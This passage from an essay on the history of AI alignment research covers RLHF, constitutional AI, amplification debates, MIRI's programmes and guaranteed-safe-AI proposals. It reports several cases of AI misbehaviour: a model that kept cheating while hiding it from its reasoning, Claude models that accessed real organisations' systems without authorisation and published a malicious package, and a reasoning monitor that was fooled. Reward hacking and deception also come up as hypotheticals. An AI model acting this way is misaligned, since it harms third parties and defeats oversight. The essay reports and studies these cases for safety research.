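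If so, the reasoning will become less informative as models get better at thinking without writing, and this seems to be happening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can also make written reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

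At its best, a model's written reasoning is transparent in the plainest sense, because anyone can follow it. It adds little transparency in the other two senses, since people don't know why training leads a model to write one step and not another, and no proof connects what the model writes to what it does.

Researchers are now looking inside the network for what the model doesn't write out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. They found reasoning and reactions that never appeared in the model's output. But they report that these concepts are a small, privileged set on top of much more automatic processing. The method could therefore also miss a goal that shapes the model's behavior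 automatically without ever becoming something the model is ready to say.

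## Working with trained networks as they are

Even if people can't write a network's goal or reliably read it, training might produce a network that does what they want. Most alignment research now depends on this possibility. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it was too unlikely to base plans on.

### The strategy conversation of 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, who was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited, partly paraphrased transcript.

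According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky expected that the builders of a Friendly AI would have to plan for safety from the start. He knew of no technique that could take a powerful "cognitive engine, built of arbitrary stuff" and turn it into a Friendly AI. He said one might exist, but he wasn't counting on it.

Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared the problem to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they want guarantees about what it will do. But he also thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kind of system MIRI didn't know how to make safe.

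Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a project they could add it. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because people couldn't tell exactly what its trained vision system was doing internally. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He was happy to put a statistical vision system in a Friendly AI, because it only supplies beliefs, and the rest of the AI can detect when a belief is false. He wanted much more rigour in the parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI. He worried about starting with an opaque system and trying to add Friendliness afterwards.

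They also disagreed about testing. Steinhardt trusted statistical methods and thought logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 random draws from a barrel are all good, the next one probably will be too. But he argued that this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that behaves well 10,000 times in simulation and then acts in the real world, because the real situations aren't drawn from the same set as the simulated ones.

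Steinhardt predicted that as people wanted AI to pursue goals too complicated to write by hand, they would find other ways to specify them. Yudkowsky asked who was working on how an AI should determine its values. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in thirty years. Less than four years later, Amodei helped write a paper on learning goals from human judgements, and AI companies later used the method in their products. The method doesn't solve the whole problem Yudkowsky had in mind, but Steinhardt was right that people would have a reason to work on it.

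Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about transparency. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Yudkowsky replied that programs are often opaque at first and become partly transparent only later, which is a good description of interpretability research so far.

### The case for prosaic alignment

At the time of the meeting, Paul Christiano was working on a probabilistic approach to mathematical logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop. By November 2016 he was arguing that alignment research should concentrate on *prosaic AGI*, meaning AGI that people build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. His argument had five premises:

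1. AGI might be prosaic. For thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required people to understand how to think. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%.
2. If people built one, they would not know how to align it. They could use reinforcement learning to maximise something easy to calculate, such as a company's profit, but not to make an AI carry out their wishes.
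3. Building it would not supply the missing idea. Having the AI in front of them might make researchers several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do.
4. Researchers could therefore start at once, without waiting for the details. If a solution depended on which of four equally likely designs won, guessing the design in advance would cost at most a factor of four in efficiency.
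5. The work would matter most if AGI came soon, which is also when it was most likely to be prosaic. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI was less than 15 years away.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such an AI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. And if alignment had no solution, people needed to know early, since they would then have to rely on agreements not to build the AI. His argument therefore requires only a reasonable chance that AGI will be prosaic, not optimism about alignment.

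That chance now looks much higher than 10%. The third premise has held up less well. Christiano expected prosaic AGI to come mainly from reinforcement learning, but language models first learned from human writing. As a result, researchers could now describe what they wanted in English to a system that understood them, which they could not do in 2016. Understanding a request doesn't make the system care about it, but several later training methods depend on that understanding.

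### Two lists of problems

Christiano, Amodei and Steinhardt had already helped to draw up a list of problems that researchers could study with existing systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They thought that scenarios about superintelligence often made the discussion needlessly speculative, so they used an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

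| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| side effects | knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| reward hacking | switch off its own vision, if its reward is for finding no mess |
| scalable oversight | throw away someone's phone, because it can't keep asking people what belongs to them |
| safe exploration | try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| distributional shift | use methods on a factory floor that were safe only in an office |

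Preventing side effects is harder than it looks. A designer might penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then have a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous if, for example, the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot's power to affect its surroundings. One standard measure of this power counts how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, so a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes adds very little, because it offers only two outcomes.

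MIRI published its own list in the same year. Its *New paper* announced that MIRI would split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the 2014 one. Jessica Taylor, who led the new work, explained its assumptions in the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The work assumed that future systems would be more powerful versions of current machine learning, that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was a good idea to build AGI for limited tasks such as curing cancer. She was not confident that all three were true. In the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case*, one commenter called this a relatively pessimistic scenario, because it left little time and assumed AI not much more principled than deep learning.

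Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight things they wanted to make an AI do:

- notice when its training examples don't settle how to treat a new case;
- imitate people who are doing difficult tasks;
- help a human overseer judge what it has done;
- pursue goals about the world itself, not about its own sensor readings;
- learn concepts that exclude strange borderline cases;
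- achieve its goal with few side effects;
- stop once it has achieved the goal well enough;
- avoid the usual incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

MIRI used the example of a cooking robot with an empty fridge to show how two of these differ. A robot that notices ambiguity asks whether the cat counts as food, while one with conservative concepts assumes the cat doesn't.

#### Noticing ambiguous examples

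Taylor and colleagues introduced the ambiguity problem with the doubtful story about the army's tank detector. If every tank in the training photographs is under a cloudy sky, a good learner should detect that it has no examples of tanks in sunshine and ask for clarification.

In an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. When a new case arrives, it answers if the rules agree and outputs "I don't know" if they don't. After each "I don't know", it receives the right answer and drops the rules that were wrong.

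This works well for the small loan example, where four policies fit records that cover six of the eight kinds of applicant. When an applicant of a seventh kind arrives, two of the policies approve the loan and two refuse it, so the program refers the case to a loan officer and keeps the two policies that match the officer's decision. It does the same for the eighth kind and so identifies the bank's policy without making a mistake.

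Taylor pointed out two serious limits of the method. It works only for simple sets of rules, and the true rule has to be in the set. If the loan officer also considers something the program has no record of, such as an applicant's savings, none of the program's policies is right, and it may give wrong answers with high confidence.

Allowing every possible rule does not solve this. For any new image, exactly half of the rules that fit the old images would classify it as a yes and half as a no, so the learner would need to be given the answer for every image it hadn't seen.

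Taylor tried a weaker requirement, which allows the AI's initial beliefs to be wrong as long as, for some number k, they give every possible rule at least 1/k of the probability it deserves. She thought the first results were somewhat promising. She later wrote in a personal account, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, that this line of thought looked like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that.

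Progress on the other seven problems was slow too, which Taylor thought was mainly because they were very hard. The group had chosen them because they looked important and plausibly solvable, without a strong sense of how to solve them. They were also a poor fit for theorists, because it was often unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. Although Taylor officially led the agenda, she had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction. MIRI's attempt to work on machine learning thus failed partly because it applied the methods of its 2014 agenda to problems that did not suit them.

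### Training on human preferences

The approach that companies adopted started with experiments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train an agent to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and chooses the better one.
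2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving the agent's behaviour at each moment a score.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to get high scores from the reward model.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total scores that the reward model gives to the two clips. Its prediction is

chance that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Gradient descent adjusts the reward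 model to reduce the total loss. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that 10% of choices are random, so the model never assigns any choice a probability above 95%.

In the best-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, though no one had written a formula for a good backflip. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

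Christiano and colleagues also had a rough way to detect ambiguity. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

The agent failed in a more revealing way when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early play. This supports Hibbard's decision to drop the hard-wiring from his plan and let the AI keep learning from people. But continued learning doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the agent is still trained to satisfy a learned stand-in for what people want.

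### From comparisons to written principles

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. They first trained it on answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its answers, and then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They subtracted a penalty from the score when GPT-3 drifted too far from its earlier behaviour, because unrestricted training on the score leads to answers that the reward model overrates. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

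Later that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements with written principles, a method they called *constitutional AI*. A model answers a question, criticises its answer using a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and developers use its choices to train the reward model. In the original experiments, people still judged which answers were helpful, but the AI judged which were harmless.

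By 2025, much of the training of leading models used tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. Such training needs no human comparisons, but it brings back the reward-hacking problem whenever the check is imperfect. Developers also used written rules more. In December 2024, OpenAI described a method that teaches models the text of its safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new constitution for its Claude models, much of which explains why the company wants them to behave in certain ways.

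This recalls Yudkowsky's hope in 2001 that an AI would learn its programmers' reasons as well as their judgements. But his AI was to have a stated goal it could revise in light of those reasons, whereas training on the constitution changes Claude's weights. The trained model may act on the reasons, or it may only be good at writing about them.

### Can trained overseers check stronger systems?

Human preferences are a poor guide when people can't judge the work. In her 2016 talk, Taylor gave the example of an AI rewarded for writing a good story. The AI might copy an existing story, which is much easier than detecting the copy by searching everything ever written. A more capable AI could manipulate the judge.

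Christiano proposed solving this by building stronger overseers out of weaker ones. Developers would first train an AI to do roughly what a person could do in a short time, such as a day. Many copies would then work together on a harder question by dividing it into parts. Developers would train a new AI to give the group's answers directly, use copies of that AI to form a more capable group, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved similarly, by training its network to imitate the moves it found through a longer search.

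In March 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that a group of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He imagined a huge bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole task. Each is clever enough to learn algebra in that day. He asked whether together they could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand. If they did so only by following rules they didn't understand, he argued, their good intentions would have no effect on how anyone used the method.

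Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is searching for results that people don't want. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching, and to combine them in ways that add none. He thought experiments were needed to find out whether people can divide hard thinking into small pieces like this.

Yudkowsky very much liked the plan's idea of exactly imitating a good person, because the imitation would be as good as that person and its work would contain no hidden extras. Ordinary training offers no such assurance. If developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that the program solves it, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as sending out radio signals by the way it uses the computer's memory. But exact imitation is extremely difficult. For example, playing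 Go indistinguishably from a particular master is harder than beating him. An AI able to imitate people that well would already be dangerous, and a less exact imitation might not be as good as the person it imitates.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was unrealistic and said he wasn't relying on it. His approach instead required that a smarter overseer could see how a weaker AI was thinking well enough to notice hidden purposes, and that developers could make a trained AI reliable even in the worst case. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed".

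Yudkowsky gave a longer list of what would change his mind. Imperfect imitations would have to remain good, even in large groups and after several rounds of copying. The groups would have to be capable enough to matter, and their members' goodness would still have to determine what the groups did. Developers would also need a way to get honest imitations out of AI they didn't yet trust, without using millions of human samples or making the system a million times slower. He thought a slowdown of about 20 to 1 might be acceptable, but Christiano thought even 10 to 1 would almost certainly doom the plan.

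Yudkowsky and Christiano each saw some value in the other's work. Yudkowsky wanted donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use, and admitted that no MIRI paper could align an AGI either. Christiano thought MIRI's theoretical work would help a little but would mostly postpone the hard problems, unless people intended to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether.

By 2022 they agreed more about the danger, but no more about how to respond to it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that AI might well take control from humanity permanently. He also agreed that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it in time. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments before the stakes reached that point. Developers train AI continuously as it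 becomes more capable, so it does not have to go from weak and safe to superintelligent in one step. He also wrote that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

The strongest models of 2026 have not settled the argument about building overseers, because developers did not make them by combining weak imitations of people. Developers rely heavily on rewarding results, the kind of training Christiano hoped to limit. Interpretability research has made some progress towards his first requirement, but nobody can yet inspect a leading model and rule out hidden purposes.

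### Claude models on the real internet

Preference training works well enough in everyday use that a very large number of people rely on the resulting models. These models usually follow instructions and respond to the purpose of a request, and they refuse many harmful requests. It is less clear whether this good behaviour lasts in unfamiliar situations, and some evidence on that question emerged by accident in 2026.

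In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. An outside company had built the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

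In September Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation as too simple. The explanation had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After a closer study, Anthropic identified two kinds of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on (*biased reasoning*), and they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm (*recklessness*).

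In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and real computers installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran it from various points in the record with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task.

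The other models behaved somewhat differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that it did not have permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It also searched about 481 million records of tests and training runs and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring, but the search looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed other kinds of misbehaviour, and a Claude model did much of the reviewing. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

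These results give Christiano's side some support. The failures did not end in catastrophe, researchers could reproduce and study them, and later models did better. In one simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning.

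But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe, and the company could not find a single cause. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor, too, that nothing was real. Not all such cases were due to a configuration mistake. In a separate test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

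Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that good behaviour in simulations might not carry over to the real world. The improvement from 80% to 30% was measured in simulations. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in those tests. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the same models would do on the real internet.

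## Attempts to design an alternative to trained networks

Nobody has written the goals of a trained network, even one that behaves well after training on human preferences. A few researchers tried to avoid this problem by building AI in some other way. MIRI made the most direct attempt. In 2017, a year after publishing its agenda on machine learning, it began looking for a replacement for gradient descent, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in the project. Most later proposals still use trained networks, but people design the part of the system that determines whether the networks' outputs can be trusted.

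### MIRI's search for new foundations

Nate Soares announced the programme in 2018 and said it had grown out of separate ideas from himself, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Its most ambitious aim was to find a method of optimization as general as gradient descent, but with results that people could understand and align.

It also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", without going back to the hand-written rules and symbols of older AI. It planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than any yet put into software.

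MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which every piece of data and every function has a *type*. The computer rejects a program whose types don't fit together. In ordinary Haskell, a function that returns the first item of a list accepts any list and crashes if the list is empty. Some languages have *dependent types*, which can include facts such as the length of a list. In these languages, a programmer can require a list with at least one item, and the computer accepts the program only if it can establish that the list will never be empty. The type is a small specification, and passing the check proves that the program meets it.

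According to MIRI (2019), experience with such languages was useful in its research. MIRI had also hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who wanted to make languages that were both fast and suited to strong formal guarantees. Soares considered this goal very ambitious.

Soares did not promise that the new methods would match machine learning in speed, efficiency or ease of use, and he wrote that they would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He thought they could still matter by clearing up some of the confusion about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. People who later built AGI could then use the ideas, even if they never used MIRI's code.

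He compared one possible result to interval arithmetic. A computer working to three decimal places stores 1/3 as 0.333, and the user may not know how large the error is. With interval arithmetic, it stores a lower and an upper limit, 0.333 and 0.334. If it then multiplies by 3, it reports that the answer is between 0.999 and 1.002. This takes more computation, but the user always knows how large the error could be. The proof that the loan network rejects everyone with a late payment used the same kind of calculation.

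### Why MIRI kept the work private

An insight into alignment might be more dangerous than interval arithmetic. Soares pointed out that probability theory by itself can't classify a picture of a cat, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A successful theory of optimization might likewise help people build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI therefore decided to keep most results private unless someone specifically chose to release them.

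Soares also favored the policy because he thought half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and writing them up would take time from research. MIRI's researchers also reported that they held back from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. But Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

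The case for keeping MIRI's research secret to avoid speeding up AI was strongest if AGI was still far away. Soares noted that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence it. Deep learning turned out to be much closer to AGI than MIRI had once expected, so the secrecy probably prevented less harm than Soares had feared publishing would cause. It still denied outsiders the chance to find mistakes in the research.

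### The end of the programme

At the end of 2019, MIRI's research team was about to reach 20 people, after doubling in size in two years. MIRI had spent around $6 million that year and planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Soares reported steady progress, though less than he had expected. For example, he and his colleagues might notice that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into becoming less confused, and expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

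A year later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In the update from MIRI (2020), he said he did not know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive.

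Some of the researchers left MIRI, while others tried to rescue the project or moved to different experiments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It did not hold a fundraiser that winter because it had no settled plan to present to donors.

Soares's three explanations have different implications for a new attempt. A better team might overcome bad execution, and more time might overcome difficulty, but neither would help if the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't judge which explanation is right, because MIRI has not published the designs or the code. They also can't tell whether the "steady progress" of 2019 was real, or whether any prototype did something useful on a small scale.

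The failure to design an alternative is weak evidence that none exists, but stronger evidence that one was unlikely to arrive in time. Neural networks took more than half a century to get from the first simple trainable network to AlexNet, and a team of about twenty would have had to move much faster.

MIRI published some of the theory it was developing alongside its private work. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a method of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Taylor had run into this problem, among others, when she tried to make an AI notice ambiguous examples.

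### From alignment research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work. Early in 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-4 had made some of its staff think that dangerous AGI might need few or no new ideas. In a poll of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Meanwhile, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was.

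Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to think that people are not smart enough to attempt alignment. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people. The same announcement included a dissenting view that MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning and should work on the technical side of safety standards.

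By the time of its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and still supported a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, slightly more than in 2020. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, its highest total so far. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Its reserves roughly tripled. MIRI has not used the money to resume the search for a new kind of AI. Its new projects in 2026 include a news channel called AI StopWatch.

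### Copying the way people think

In February 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, suggested a different way to avoid opaque AI, which Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour called *cognitive emulation*. They wanted to build systems that solve problems for the same reasons people can, so that a chess program would be good at chess in the way a human player is. People have long experience of how other people think and where they go wrong, so the limits of such a system should be easier to predict.

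The system could still contain trained networks, but its builders would give each one a small job and design how the jobs fit together, instead of training one large network to do everything. They would also try to keep the parts they didn't understand few and limited.

Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's plan was that a group may lack the good qualities of its parts, and the same objection applies here. A language model's written steps may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer. If Sutton's bitter lesson holds for such systems, a competitor who trains the whole system at once will get better results.

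### Programs that carry their own proofs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wanted to keep what networks learn but not the networks themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, divided the work into four steps:

1. Find a method that does the job. Trained AI is already better than people at this for many tasks.
2. Write a specification that the program must meet. People stay in charge of this, with help from AI.
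3. Write the program. AI does this, perhaps after interpretability tools have worked out what a network learned.
4. Prove that the program meets the specification. AI finds the proof, and a small, simple program checks it.

The finished program would usually be ordinary code, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. It would come with its proof, and computer chips would not run a powerful program without one. Machines that make DNA would not make a molecule without a proof that it was safe. A terrorist trying to use AI to design and release a virus would then face a check at each stage.

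This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof. Even a superintelligence that wanted to deceive its makers could not prove a false theorem. The simpler uses also look valuable whether or not AGI is dangerous. "Nobody can log in without a valid password" is easy to specify, and security could be better. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000.

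The hardest part of the plan is turning what a network has learned into ordinary code. This may work for sorting a list or running a pacemaker. But much of what a language model learns is a huge collection of facts and patterns, and nobody knows whether people could verify a program that held them all. So the plan looks better suited to programs for specific tasks than to an AGI.

### A guarantee for the loan network

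Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, did not insist on replacing the network. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 researchers, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people in AI. They wanted to surround an AI with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
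- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The loan network shows why a world model is necessary. The earlier proof about late payments covered only the network's inputs and outputs. The bank wants to know whether borrowers will repay, which depends on the world outside the network.

Suppose the bank's analysts estimate the chance of default for each kind of applicant. They aren't certain, so they give ranges. These estimates are the world model. The specification is that no approved loan may have more than a 5% chance of default. The network approves three kinds of applicant, none with a late payment, and the verifier checks the worst case for each:

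| Approved applicants | Chance of default | Always within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| little debt, no steady job | 2–4% | yes |
| little debt, steady job | 1–2% | yes |
| heavy debt, steady job | 3–6% | no |

The verifier can't certify the network, because some of the loans might have a 6% chance of default. The bank could retrain the network or collect better data to narrow the range. Or it could add a gate that sends applicants with heavy debt to a loan officer. With the gate in place, the verifier can prove that every loan the system approves automatically is within the limit, even if no one has worked out what A and B mean.

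People designed the specification, the verifier and the gate, while the network is as opaque as before. The world model could be either designed or trained. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the options for each component by how much safety they would provide, and some of the steps are far apart:

| | Little assurance | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can read | a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully checked | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
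| Specification | people judge the system by their intuitions | exact rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | improvised tests | automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | a proof short enough for people to read |

In this ranking, a specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI is just above people's intuitions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is roughly this kind of specification.

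Dalrymple and colleagues did not think testing alone could justify confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also can't easily rule out deceptive alignment. The researchers compared AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

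### When the world model is wrong

The usual objection to all such proposals is that something proved about a model may not be true of the world. Suppose the bank has added the gate, and a recession then doubles every applicant's chance of defaulting. Applicants with little debt and no steady job now have a 4–8% chance of defaulting, so the loans no longer meet the limit even though the proof contains no mistake.

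Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. If a proof covers n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the specification holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. MIRI had hoped that proofs would stop small risks from adding up in a self-rewriting AI, but here the risk is in the assumptions, so a proof doesn't remove it. (The real probability may be higher than the formula gives, since not every error in the model leads to harm.)

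Some critics think the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, as the loan ranges do. They also argue that an AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be possible to model well. Finally, they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

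Writing the assumptions down is useful, because people can then argue about them. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. An AI's accurate picture of the world might be in weights nobody can read, so people may not be able to build an equally accurate model they can check. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe whichever one the person does. They mention Kosoy's mathematics as one of several ways to do this. The method can easily become too cautious. For example, if a bank's model includes a borrower who takes the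 money and disappears, no loan can pass the safety requirement.

Physics raises a similar problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". This seems less serious than the trouble with people, because present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. But they add that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the details of human cells.

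Attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. The proofs were based on the assumption that the hardware would work properly.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to specify what the AI must not do. Engineers do this routinely for limited requirements, such as keeping a drone away from walls. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

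One option Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is to write the rule in formal logic and let a trained network decide what its terms refer to. The rule might be "no action may harm a person", with a network that has learned from examples to recognise harm. This raises the same problem that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about with smiles. The verifier can prove that the AI never does anything the network classifies as harm, but it can't prove that the network classifies harm as people would.

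A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop being a good guide to harm once a capable AI is trying to satisfy it. In the loan example, the bank specified a low default rate. A borrower who skips meals to make the payments has not defaulted, so this harm does not violate the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these difficulties are serious, but reply that most approaches to AI safety face them too. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different answers. This would have helped with the smiley faces, because a system that produced one and asked how to classify it would have exposed the ambiguity. People would still have to answer the questions, and nobody knows how many there would be.

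### Bengio's Scientist AI

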